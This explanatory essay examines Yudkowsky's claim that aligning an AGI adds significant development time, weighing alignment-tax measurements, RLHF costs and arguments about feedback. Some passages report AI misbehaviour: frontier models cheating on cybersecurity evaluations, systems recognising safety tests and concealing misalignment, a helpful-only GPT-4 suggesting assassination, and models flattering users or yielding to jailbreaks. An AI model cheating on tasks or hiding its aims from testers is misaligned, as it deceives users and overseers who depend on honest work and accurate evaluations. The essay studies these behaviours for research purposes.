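# Yudkowsky's claim that aligning an AGI adds significant development time

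## What the page claims and how it argues

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and reason across most domains at or above human level. An AGI is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend, even when it is powerful enough not to. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued that an aligned AGI will ordinarily take much longer to build than an unaligned one (50% longer, or two years longer). If several developers are working at once, a delay that long could decide which of them finishes first.

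Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. The page is dated 22 February 2017 and appeared on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles where an author could add propositions for readers to vote on.

### Orthogonality and the alignment tax

Yudkowsky wrote for people who already accepted the orthogonality thesis, the idea that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. An AI able to run a pharmaceutical company could in principle use the same skill to make paperclips, and a more intelligent version would only make more paperclips. Developers who want an AI to have good goals therefore have to build them in, because making it more intelligent will not produce them.

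The thesis leaves open how much work that is. If good behaviour had a short and simple specification, orthogonality could be true and alignment could still take little work. Yudkowsky relied on further propositions to rule this out. He wrote that denying any of them amounts to holding that it is easy to specify a decision function fit for an unlimited superintelligence, in which case much of the burdensome caution he had in mind would be unnecessary.

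Researchers call the extra cost of aligning a system the alignment tax. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, split it into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability. OpenAI's first InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, lost ground on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Leike suggested measuring such a loss by the extra computing power the aligned model needs to catch up. If it must write two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.
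- A development tax is effort and money: researchers' time, computing power, pay for the people who rate the model's answers. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop.
- A time-to-deployment tax is calendar time. It runs from a pretrained model, which has learned from a mass of text but has had no training in how to behave, to a sufficiently aligned one. For GPT-3 this took Leike's team about nine months. Later, with data and code to reuse, they could do it in three.

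Yudkowsky's claim is about calendar time, so the time-to-deployment tax is the closest measure, though only a loose match. Leike counts time from when the pretrained model exists, while Yudkowsky compares whole projects from start to finish. In *AI alignment*, an Arbital overview he began in 2015, Yudkowsky denied that the work divides into building an advanced AI and then, separately, getting it to produce good outcomes. He compared it to bridge engineering, which has no separate theory of "bridge safety" because staying up is part of what engineers design a bridge to do. On that view, much of the delay comes while developers are still building the system, and Leike's measure would miss it. Leike also warned against extrapolating from his estimates in months, because the techniques behind them will at some point stop working on more capable models.

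In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) made nearly the same distinctions about AI projects in a race. An aligned AI can compete on performance, cost or date, and it is date-competitive if its makers can finish it sooner than their rivals or not much later. A project can do well on two of these and still lose because of the third. Kokotajlo described a hypothetical very rapid takeoff in which one team's system is twice as capable at half the price, but the team loses because it needed 100 more days.

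### The proposition

Yudkowsky set two "reasonably attainable" development paths side by side.

- The careful project builds an aligned advanced AI. It hurries where it can, but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%.
- The corner-cutting project builds an unaligned, unlimited superintelligence and cuts every corner it can.

Yudkowsky compared a careful AGI project with a less careful one that had access to the same ideas and discoveries about AGI capabilities and similar computing power. He claimed that the careful project "will require at least 50% longer serial time to complete", or two years longer, whichever is less.

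Serial time is the calendar time from start to finish, rather than the total hours worked. A lab can divide those hours among more staff, but it still has to build a system before testing it.

Suppose the corner-cutting project takes T years. For the proposition to be true, the careful project must take at least min(0.5T, 2) years more.

| Corner-cutting project (T) | Half of T | Delay required | Careful project takes at least | Delay as a share of T |
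|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 1.5 years | 50% |
| 4 years | 2 years | 2 years | 6 years | 50% |
| 10 years | 5 years | 2 years | 12 years | 20% |

The 50% and two-year limits are equal for a four-year project. For longer projects, Yudkowsky's claim requires only two extra years, which is a smaller percentage the longer the project is. In the rest of the page he usually shortens the claim to "at least 50% more" time and leaves out the two-year limit. For any project longer than four years, that is a stronger claim than the one he put to a vote.

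A project can meet the 25% condition and still expect to fail nearly three times in four, and the added time is what a team in a hurry would need to reach even those odds. A team that wanted 90% would presumably need longer. Yudkowsky also restricted the claim to the default or ordinary case, so one project that aligned its AI quickly would be evidence against the claim but wouldn't refute it. The condition of shared knowledge rules out one way the careful team might make up time, because if its safety research turned up a better way of building AGI, the corner-cutting team would by assumption have it too.

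Less obviously, the two paths end in different systems. Leike's performance tax compares an aligned model with its own unaligned baseline. Yudkowsky compares an "advanced AI" with an "unlimited superintelligence", so the gap between the finishing dates combines the time alignment adds with the effect of building different systems. The aligned system may well be less capable. Later in the page he has in mind a Task AGI, which carries out limited jobs that people give it, and a team might need less capability for that than for a superintelligence. This would shorten the careful path and make the proposition harder to satisfy. But the corner-cutting team can let its AI improve itself, and may cover much of the distance to superintelligence with little work by its own staff. Yudkowsky did not try to separate these effects from the time added by alignment itself.

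Yudkowsky said he wrote the page for "multiple questioners", whom he did not name, who seemed to accept orthogonality but mostly doubted that an aligned AGI would take significantly longer to develop. He gave an overview of where they might disagree with him, to be expanded later if needed.

### The outside view: what strict demands cost elsewhere

To take the outside view of a project is to ignore its particulars and look at how similar projects turned out. On the Arbital page Yudkowsky names six demands that a customer might make of a system. To the best of his knowledge, any one of them normally adds at least 50% to development time when it is strong instead of minimal:

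- safety of any kind
- robust behaviour in new situations that come only once and that nobody can test in advance
- robust behaviour under strong forces
- reliable avoidance of a single catastrophic failure
- resilience against strong optimisation, which can drive a system down unusual paths of execution
- conformity to the complicated details of what a user wants

An aligned AGI would plausibly have to meet all of them.

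Most of Yudkowsky's analogies come from engineering. Nobody can correct a space probe after launch, so engineers check and test it with extraordinary care beforehand. A rocket would be far cheaper to design if explosions were not a problem. NASA got almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the cost per line, by putting every element through several reviews and careful lines of approval. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, had to keep their code more minimal than larger Linux projects do, and Yudkowsky guesses that approving each element added a lot more than 50% to the time per function point, a unit of software functionality. He thinks surgery on a person probably takes at least 50% longer than an equally complex operation on a large plant would if surgeons were allowed to kill one plant in ten. He also compares professional cryptography with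 an amateur's cipher, and nuclear power stations with coal ones. His last example is hospital equipment, where he counts only the testing that helps keep patients alive and leaves out the cost of bureaucracy.

Yudkowsky offers these cases from general knowledge, without measurements, and qualifies several with "probably". Only OpenBSD and surgery come with a figure for time. The NASA figure is money per line of code, and spending a hundred times as much per line need not make development even 50% longer if the agency could hire more reviewers. How closely any of these cases resembles AI development is a separate dispute.

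Yudkowsky gives several reasons for the extra time. Strict demands require whole new modules, properties that hold everywhere in a system, and many small local additions. A complicated target takes a longer back-and-forth to shape the system towards it. Ideas and changes need more layers of approval. Tests of the whole system and its parts are longer and deeper. The team also has to give up quick solutions that would have been fine if failure were acceptable. A bigger team could most easily absorb the extra modules, since people can write many of them in parallel. Shaping, approval and testing can't start until there is something to shape, approve or test, so they affect serial time more directly.

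Yudkowsky then draws on the history of AI research, citing the story that computer vision was once assigned to two undergraduates as a summer project. He infers that people relying on untrained intuition consistently underestimate how much work an AI problem will take, and should revise their estimates upward. He anticipates the objection that an AGI advanced enough to solve narrow problems such as vision on its own might also solve alignment. He again appeals to orthogonality, arguing that general intelligence does not bring alignment with it, and that an AI can learn to identify natural, empirical concepts without learning to identify concepts loaded with human values. He concludes that alignment is separate AI work that somebody has to do at an early stage, when people's estimates are at their worst.

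Orthogonality supports one part of that answer, the claim that an intelligent system need not *care* about what people value. It doesn't settle whether such a system would *understand* those values, and an AI that already did might leave its developers with less work.

### The inside view: overengineering

Yudkowsky's argument about the project itself starts from the builders' ignorance. People do build things that work without fully understanding them, but the successful ones are usually far stronger than they need to be. Some Roman bridges are still standing after two thousand years, though they probably weren't required to last that long. Builders must use more stone than necessary throughout a bridge unless they understand loads and materials well enough to make one that only just stays up.

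Yudkowsky argues that, on any short timescale, AGI developers will be in the Romans' position of not knowing in advance which part of the system will come close to failing. He compares this with the Space Shuttle, whose O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets, behaved unexpectedly. If the engineers had known the seals would be the problem, they could have strengthened them and left the rest alone. A team without that knowledge has to strengthen everything. Yudkowsky concludes that whoever survives the problem will have arrived with a long list of precautions, some of them expensive, and will have been right not to rely on the minimum.

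His own list is a tentative one, of costs he "imagines" might arise. Several items concern how the team builds the system:

- The AI may optimise only those parts of itself that are small enough to be relatively safe and that nobody vitally needs to understand in full. Programmers have to produce by hand what the corner-cutting project gets from its AI's self-improvement.
- Real value alignment is a set of additional functions, over and above a reward button or training to obey orders.
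- The team must build new components for transparency and monitoring. One might be a largely separate AI, trained on different data, that inspects the first for problems.
- At points in the system that the team has to trust, it cannot simply install an enormous neural network, because nobody could see well enough what the network was doing.
- Every new optimisation method needs reworking so that the AI stays within limited tasks, and then everyone has to study it for ways in which it might end in disaster.
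- The team cannot rent computers from Amazon, since it does not trust Amazon with the code and does not want the AI in close contact with the internet.

Other items slow the project while the AI is running. Some designs require a human to review every major event, so the system can go no faster than its reviewers. Before the AI acts, its operators talk with it at length about what it expects to happen, while programmers slow it down to read its internal reasoning. When something strange happens, the careful team stops to find out why, whereas its rival would try one patch after another until the system seemed to work again. Yudkowsky adds drily that the careful project "perhaps does a tad more testing".

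The delays in operation are the list's strongest support for a claim about serial time. A lab with more money can buy its own computers instead of using Amazon's, but it can't as easily avoid waiting for a person to understand what a machine is about to do. Some of the construction items assume that an AGI is assembled from parts, a few of them simple enough to trust. Developers of the language models Leike describes instead pretrain one large network and shape its behaviour afterwards, so it isn't obvious where a rule against large networks at trusted points would apply.

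Yudkowsky expected objections to particular items but did not think they would matter much. He argued that anyone with a concrete plan for aligning an AI will have a list of methods that need close inspection, rule out certain designs and take more work. He expected one important idea on that list to need 500% more work than planned, or to depend on solving a deep problem in AI, and he thought the planners would not be shocked. He also argued that alignment could be "easy in theory" and still add 50% to development time in practice, because a team usually takes longer when it must get even an easy property right the first time, in novel software, under conditions it cannot fully test beforehand.

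### The charge of uncorrected optimism

Yudkowsky had trouble seeing what objection was left once someone granted orthogonality and accepted that alignment is not completely trivial. He allowed that he might be missing a premise. Otherwise, he could explain the disagreement only as a failure to correct for optimism, and he acknowledged that this was psychologizing.

Yudkowsky had an ordinary correction in mind. People who expect tomorrow's surprises to be mostly unpleasant should lengthen their estimates today, without waiting for proof that a particular delay will occur. He suspected that his questioners were imagining alignment as a futuristic scenario, either dark or normal, when they should have been treating it as a software project. Could a team deliver a mission-critical feature that affects every part of a product, to a high standard of reliability, in just 10% more time than a team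 that leaves the feature out and cuts all the corners?

He also recalled an experiment in which students gave the same forecasts for the "average case" as for the "best case", and the actual outcomes were slightly worse than their "worst case". He had cited sources for these results in an earlier essay, *Planning Fallacy*, named after people's tendency to expect their own projects to go to plan even when they know that most similar projects ran late. For the match between best guess and best case, he cited *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* by Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000). The paper's own summary says, a little more loosely, that people's plans "normally resemble best-case scenarios".

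The figures for all three kinds of forecast come from Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were near the end of an honours thesis and asked when each would finish. The students took 55.5 days on average, excluding four who had still not finished two semesters later.

| Forecast | Average prediction | Students who finished by then |
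|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The actual time was about 64% longer than the best guess. It was a week longer than the worst case, though that gap was not statistically significant. The best guess and the best case differed by six and a half days, so this study alone does not show that they were indistinguishable. Yudkowsky also reports in *Planning Fallacy* on a later study by the same group, in which students gave the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish an academic project. Only 13%, 19% and 45% of them, respectively, finished by those dates.

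Students greatly underestimate how long their own projects will take, but it is harder to infer the proposition from this, because corner-cutting projects run late too. If someone expects the corner-cutting project to take four years and the careful one 10% longer, or 4.4 years, and both overrun by the students' 64%, they take about 6.6 and 7.2 years. The careful project is still only 10% slower, and the gap of about eight months is far below the two years that the proposition requires. Yudkowsky's argument works only if people underestimate the alignment work much more than the rest of the project. His remarks on novel AI problems give some reason to think they do, but the data on thesis students provide no evidence of it.

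Buehler and colleagues also found that people overestimated how long someone else would take to finish a task. Yudkowsky's questioners were judging two hypothetical projects, so unless they pictured themselves running one, these experiments give little reason to expect optimism from them. The same research better supports the outside view, since the optimistic bias disappeared among students told to connect their forecasts with relevant past experience. It is hard to decide which experience is relevant to AGI, though, because nobody had finished either kind of project when Yudkowsky wrote.

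## The case that the added time is small or negative

People who expect alignment to add little time, or even to save some, draw partly on results from large language models, which did not yet exist when Yudkowsky made his claim. Developers have since trained many of these models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and some have published the resources this required. Another part of the case is older and starts from an aim that Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, set out in the same month as Yudkowsky's page.

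### Reducing the tax

The wiki entry *Alignment tax* summarises Christiano's division of responses to the tax into paying it and reducing it. Paying it involves persuading individual developers to accept the tax, or helping rivals coordinate so that they all accept it, while reducing it involves research into ways to align AI with fewer extra resources. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), noted that this puts much strategy and policy work on the paying side, since its purpose is to help developers take on extra technical work.

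In his 2020 talk *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano described two ways researchers can reduce the tax. One, which he associated with Yudkowsky's institute, is to advance kinds of AI that are easier to align, such as systems whose beliefs about the world people can read. The other is to take the algorithms developers already use and look for aligned versions that perform just as well.

Christiano's own work follows the latter course. He picks a particular algorithm, works out how it could cause trouble and looks for a safer variant. To stay competitive with the original, the variant can't need special engineering for every new use, require much more data or computing power, or rule out techniques that rivals are free to use. He would count a strategy as a success if the share of resources spent on alignment fell towards zero as AI became more powerful.

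The hardest part of aligning an AGI is supervising a system that is better at a task than its supervisors. People can train an AI to plan cities as well as a human planner by rating its plans, but they can't reliably rate plans better than any they could devise, short of spending billions to build the cities. Christiano proposed iterated amplification, in which a person working with several AI assistants judges work that no person could judge alone. Developers train the next AI on those judgments, and it becomes the new assistant. If this worked, supervision would improve at the same pace as the system, and developers would not have to stop at each stage to invent a new method. Christiano said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* that he expected the research to be useful even if iterated amplification wasn't the answer, because other approaches would probably run into some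 of the same subproblems.

One critic asked whether Christiano meant that a fixed amount of work could turn any AI into an equally efficient aligned one, which seemed obviously false to the critic. Christiano thought that for each design there is probably either an aligned equivalent or an argument for why nobody can align it. Proof that a design can't be aligned might persuade developers to coordinate. The critic doubted that it would, because developers would assume that some other competitive design could be aligned.

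Another objection is that the added calendar time depends on how much alignment research is done before the careful project begins. Researchers might spend several years trying to make a system robust without either succeeding or finding a fundamental obstacle. Even a method that adds 1% to the cost of a system could take years to discover. The project can use such a method with almost no delay if researchers have already found it, but otherwise has to wait or do the research itself. Yudkowsky's comparison doesn't specify how much is known about alignment when the two teams start, and Christiano's programme could shorten the delay a great deal by increasing that knowledge beforehand.

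### What developers have measured

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave Anthropic's language models a 4,600-word prompt, which is about the easiest intervention there is. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without tuning it for any test. The team compared models with and without the prompt, at sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

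On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse, but the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better with it. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every model size, though changes to the formatting affected them much more. Askell and colleagues concluded that this kind of alignment does little harm to the performance of large models. They also warned that more intensive interventions might do more harm, and did not expect a prompt to produce fully aligned behaviour.

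*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers and to rank the model's answers. It trained GPT-3 to imitate the written answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and then used those predictions as the reward for further training. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

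The added computing was small. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. For the largest InstructGPT, imitation training took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, about 0.13% and 1.6% of the pretraining figure.

The first versions of InstructGPT showed Leike's performance tax, but mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning reduced it on every affected test. The model then overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, but still lagged on translation and on two reading comprehension tests, SQuAD and DROP. On the kinds of request that customers made, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even the smallest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size.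 Ouyang and colleagues argued that, for these customers, investing in alignment was better value than training a larger model.

The calendar time was less negligible. The nine months that Leike's team needed would satisfy Yudkowsky's proposition if the corner-cutting project took 18 months or less. The later figure of three months would satisfy it only if that project took six months or less. The small amount of computing required is therefore weak evidence about calendar time, although the fall from nine months to three gives some support to the view that developers can reduce the delay through engineering.

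InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at doing what people asked, which is only part of what a careful project would need. It made up information about half as often on tasks where the answer should come from a supplied text (21% of the time against 41%). But when users explicitly asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their work on existing models did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

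Anthropic reported a similar pattern in its own models in 2022. RLHF made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters somewhat less capable and larger ones more capable. The company suggested that aligned behavior is "just another capability" that large models can learn alongside others.

However, *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes a case in which training a model to suit human preferences made it worse at handling a multi-turn conversation that began with a logic puzzle about five executives' parking spaces. One example isn't enough to establish how large or common such losses are, but it shows that they did not end with the small models of 2021.

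Alignment training has also grown more elaborate. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, describe developers using feedback from AI systems as well as from people, and some models that reason about written rules before they answer. That reasoning takes computing power every time someone uses the model, so a comparison of only training runs would leave it out. Kolt and colleagues judge the results of current methods to be mixed, because AI systems still state falsehoods, flatter their users and give in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions). The low alignment taxes on record are therefore for partial alignment, and a careful project would have to keep working until its system was good enough to trust.

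### Alignment that pays for itself

If alignment makes a system more capable, developers may want it for commercial reasons alone. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) starts from a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work with some chance of advancing capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that alignment and capabilities are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be much more hostile to capabilities work than the results showed. The survey covers researchers' views on whether such work is acceptable and compatible with alignment, but it includes no estimates of the extra resources or time that alignment requires.

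The article's main example is RLHF. Researchers developed it partly for alignment, and the leading labs all adopted it, probably more because a model without it could not compete than because they were concerned about catastrophe. GPT-4 is safer and far more useful than its base model. The article also cites o1, a model OpenAI trained to reason step by step, which improved fourfold on a difficult jailbreak test while becoming better at multi-step problems. More speculatively, it proposes building AI that takes other agents' interests into account, which might make a system both safer and better at cooperation. It concedes that the general idea is "fairly speculative and optimistic" and that RLHF probably won't scale to much more advanced AI.

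A related idea is the alignment windfall, an investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful AI and to improve its profits within three to twelve months. RLHF would qualify. Tools for seeing how a neural network works might too, since customers will pay for systems they can inspect. Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant, breaks research tasks into small steps that people can check. Its customers' reputations depend on the answers, so they are paying partly for the transparency. On this view, companies look for profitable methods among those they know about, so alignment researchers can influence them by finding and publicising more windfalls. Regulation can also help by making unsafe methods more expensive.

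But a windfall is profit, and an investment that pays for itself in a year can still delay the first release. The baseline is also a problem. A reader commenting on *The case for a negative alignment tax* pointed out that developers could tell their raters to reward only helpfulness and ignore harm. The reader doubted that this would make the model less capable, and thought it might well make it more capable. OpenAI did train an early version of GPT-4 purely to be helpful. Nathan Labenz, who tested it, found it "totally amoral", and at one point it suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow down AI progress.

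The corner-cutting project in Yudkowsky's claim would also use RLHF, and would skip only the alignment work whose benefits don't justify the effort. Comparing GPT-4 with its base model therefore shows that some techniques invented for alignment are useful, but the added time depends on what the careful team does beyond those techniques.

Another reader made the point by distinguishing several meanings of "alignment tax". One is the average amount by which effort spent on alignment reduces an AI's usefulness. Another is the gap in difficulty between the nearest achievable friendly AI that could transform society and the nearest achievable dangerous one. The average could be negative even if the gap were large, and Yudkowsky's claim is about a gap of this kind, measured in time. The article's defenders accepted the distinction in their reply. They still thought it worth looking for techniques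 so useful that nobody could compete without them, because a project that cut corners on safety would then have to adopt them too. If such a technique were also enough to make the system safe, that project would have no further safety work to skip, but no known technique comes close to meeting both conditions.

### Learning from capable models

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argued that alignment research advances through feedback. Researchers observe how a system behaves, correct any problems and observe it again, and they need capable systems to do this. If governments halted development at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, researchers could test their ideas only on models that, in Belrose's view, they could already align "pretty well".

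Belrose offered the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a natural experiment. Alignment researchers then had no general-purpose AI to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran occasional toy experiments. She judged that this achieved very little and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas, and she expected a pause to bring back the same conditions. If capabilities instead grow gradually, each model is only modestly stronger than the one before, and developers can use well-tested models to help align the next.

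On this account, developers don't have to finish a theory of alignment before they start building. Much of the alignment work happens on models they are building anyway, and if it runs alongside the rest of development, it may add little to the total time. Yudkowsky also treats alignment as part of development, but he and Belrose draw opposite conclusions about how much time it adds. Who is right depends on how often the team has to wait. Some tests can run while engineers prepare the next model, but a careful team has to stop whenever it gets a result it doesn't understand.

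Belrose also attributed less added time to alignment by separating it from robustness. By her definition, a model that users can trick into saying something harmful may still be aligned, just as a well-meaning person can be tricked. She thought that too much training against manipulation could lead an AI to treat its users as adversaries. But several of the requirements on Yudkowsky's list are for robustness, so part of the disagreement about time is over what the careful project has to deliver.

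The feedback argument is weakest where a system could deceive its testers. The central difficulty, according to the essay *Giving AIs safe motivations*, is that "you can't safely and directly test whether you're doing it right". To find out directly whether an AI would seize power if it could, developers would have to give it a real opportunity. If they test it where it cannot succeed, an AI that recognises this has a reason to behave well until it can. Kolt and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems recognised safety tests and, at times, concealed their misalignment. In that case, more testing would reassure developers without making the system any safer.

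Belrose answered that developers can read and change every connection in an artificial neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Training by gradient descent calculates how each connection should change to improve the model's score, then adjusts them all slightly in that direction. She argued that this process is almost impossible to trick, because it acts on everything inside the model, including any secret plot against the developers. It also tends to favour the simplest solution that performs well, and such a plot does nothing to improve the score.

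Christiano, who hoped for a low alignment tax, described how this could go wrong. Many networks may perform equally well in training, and some will have the wrong goals. As a system learns to predict what its trainers want, it can earn a high score by caring about the same things or by wanting to appear helpful for reasons of its own. If the two kinds of system behave identically in every training example, their scores won't steer gradient descent toward the sincere one. Belrose's answer then depends on sincerity being the simpler solution, which she argued for but did not measure.

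Even if she is right about feedback, a careful project may still need extra time. Researchers who will learn most from powerful models have a reason to save their delays until they have such models to study. A developer could accept her whole account of feedback and still plan to spend two years at that stage.

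## Where the two sides part, and the evidence on each point

Yudkowsky and the people who expect a small delay often answer different questions, because they compare the careful project with different rivals and hold it to different standards of success. If they agreed on both, they would still disagree about whether today's models are a guide to AGI, how much alignment research AI can do, and whether the extra work would make development take longer.

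### The rival

Yudkowsky compares the careful project with one that cuts every corner. People who expect a low tax usually compare it with a company that sells its models. Customers won't pay for a model that ignores them, so the company has to do some alignment work whatever it thinks about safety, and the careful project has less extra to do. The careful project could be two years behind the corner-cutting project and only two months behind the company, and both sides would be right. But its gap with the company will be that small only if customers demand most of the alignment work the careful project needs.

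Cheating is a good test of this because customers have an obvious interest in avoiding it. A model cheats when it completes a task by means that the user forbade or plainly didn't intend. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes the cybersecurity tests, in which five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to find strings of text hidden in simulated computer systems. Each task had clear rules and an intended route, such as exploiting a particular security flaw. All five models tried shortcuts, workarounds or actions that the rules prohibited. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, had a cheating rate of 14.1%.

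Models may cheat less in ordinary office work than in these tasks, which are meant to measure something close to the skill of finding an unexpected way in. Even so, commercial pressure had not removed cheating from two leading companies' products, perhaps because cheating is hard to see. AISI warns that a model can appear to have a capability when it has exploited a flaw in the test, and a customer who sees only the finished work can be similarly fooled. Companies have a strong reason to fix the faults their customers notice, but a careful project also has to fix those they don't notice.

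Some companies also do safety work that the market doesn't require. In a reply to a critic, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited strict safeguards against biological weapons and a delay to the company's Mythos model, among other examples, and said that such measures had been very costly commercially. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), who reproduced the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed about the cost but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to act in several cases. The biological safeguards are mainly meant to stop people misusing a model, which is a different problem from a model with the wrong aims. Still, a company that does this work cuts fewer corners than the project in Yudkowsky's claim, so a careful project would be less far behind it.

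None of this evidence measures the added time in months. A lab could estimate it from its own records by identifying the alignment work it would drop if it cared only about sales, then adding up how long that work delayed each model.

### The standard of success

Yudkowsky's careful project needs only a better than 25% chance of success. People who say alignment will take many years may be thinking of something closer to certainty, which can take much longer to achieve.

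Suppose one hidden flaw would ruin the project, and each extra three months of work has a 25% chance of finding and fixing it if it is still there. After *n* such periods, the chance of success is 1 − 0.75ⁿ.

| Chance of success | Extra time |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3 months |
| 50% | about 7 months |
| 90% | 2 years |
| 99% | 4 years |

Two people could agree about every fact while one says that alignment adds three months and the other says it adds four years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the corner-cutting project takes four years. Yudkowsky's proposition then requires alignment to add two years, so it is false in this example, because the careful project reaches 25% after three extra months. Someone who insists on 90% would still wait the full two extra years. A real project might also have flaws that no amount of extra time would reveal.

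A developer may also have to show that its system is safe, which takes longer than making it safe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The same models might therefore satisfy someone who wanted a good chance of safety but not someone who wanted proof.

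OpenAI spent nine months bringing InstructGPT to yet another standard, that of a usable product. Forecasters could avoid much of this confusion by giving a separate estimate for each level of confidence, as the students in the planning experiments did.

### From today's models to AGI

Developers have measured low alignment taxes on models that could do limited harm if alignment failed. These measurements are a good guide to AGI only if the tax stays level or falls as models become more capable. Yudkowsky's claim requires the tax to be high only for the system that the careful project is trying to build.

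Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay *Safety tax functions* replaces the single tax with one that varies with a technology's capability. If researchers can find a reusable solution to alignment, the tax falls to nothing once they have it. If every new system needs the same fraction of resources spent on safety, the tax stays constant. The essay treats both as special cases of a more general curve, which also depends on how confident people want to be that they are safe.

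There is an informal argument that the alignment tax rises and then falls as AI becomes more capable. An early AGI, about as intelligent as a person, would find it hard to build independent power or run a leading research lab of its own. It might try to influence the lab that made it, but the lab would be watching for this and would have far more power. By the time anyone builds a strong superintelligence, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of the theory and practice of aligning one. The tax would then be highest for mildly or moderately superintelligent AI, which is dangerous enough to need careful alignment but arrives before the methods are mature.

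The fall at the end depends on AI becoming good at questions whose answers are hard to check. One reader doubted that this would happen by default, noting that OpenAI's o1 did far better in subjects with clear right answers, such as calculus and chemistry, than in free-response writing. That comparison is from 2024 and today's models are much stronger, but answers to such questions are still hard to check.

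If the curve does have this shape, we would expect a low alignment tax today whether Yudkowsky is right or wrong. The added time would also depend heavily on the level of capability at which the careful project stops. A Task AGI of roughly human ability might come before the stretch where the tax is high, and then the added time could be small. A project that needed a moderately superintelligent system would face the highest tax.

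METR's reviews are a reason to be wary of extrapolating. Jurkovic and colleagues judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. A year earlier, METR (2025) had also relied partly on limited capabilities when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Relying on limited capabilities takes a developer almost no time, but it stops working as models improve.

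It may already be running out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The October review is weaker evidence than the November one because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For the November review, METR saw extensive private data.

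In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its new models, partly because of its experience with earlier ones. The limitations it lists include the possibility that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale", and the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

The best evidence would be how much calendar time developers need to bring each new generation of models to the same safety standard. If that time stayed short even for models capable of catastrophic harm, Yudkowsky's claim would look much weaker. Developers would also need to know that the models weren't behaving well only because they recognised the tests.

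### Research done by AI

AI now does some of the work that people would otherwise do on both projects. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. If AI can also do alignment research, the extra years Yudkowsky had in mind might shrink to months.

But AI also speeds up the corner-cutting project. Suppose that project would take *T* years without AI's help and alignment would add *D* years (four and one in this example). If AI makes capabilities work *a* times faster and alignment work *b* times faster, the careful project takes *T/a* + *D/b* years. The delay as a share of the corner-cutting project's time is then (*D/T*) × (*a/b*). AI reduces this share only if it speeds up alignment work more than capabilities work.

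| Effect of AI | Corner-cutting project | Added by alignment | Share | Is the proposition true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 1 year | 25% | No |
| Doubles the speed of both | 2 years | 6 months | 25% | No |
| Doubles the speed of capabilities work only | 2 years | 1 year | 50% | Yes |
| Doubles capabilities work, quadruples alignment work | 2 years | 3 months | 12.5% | No |

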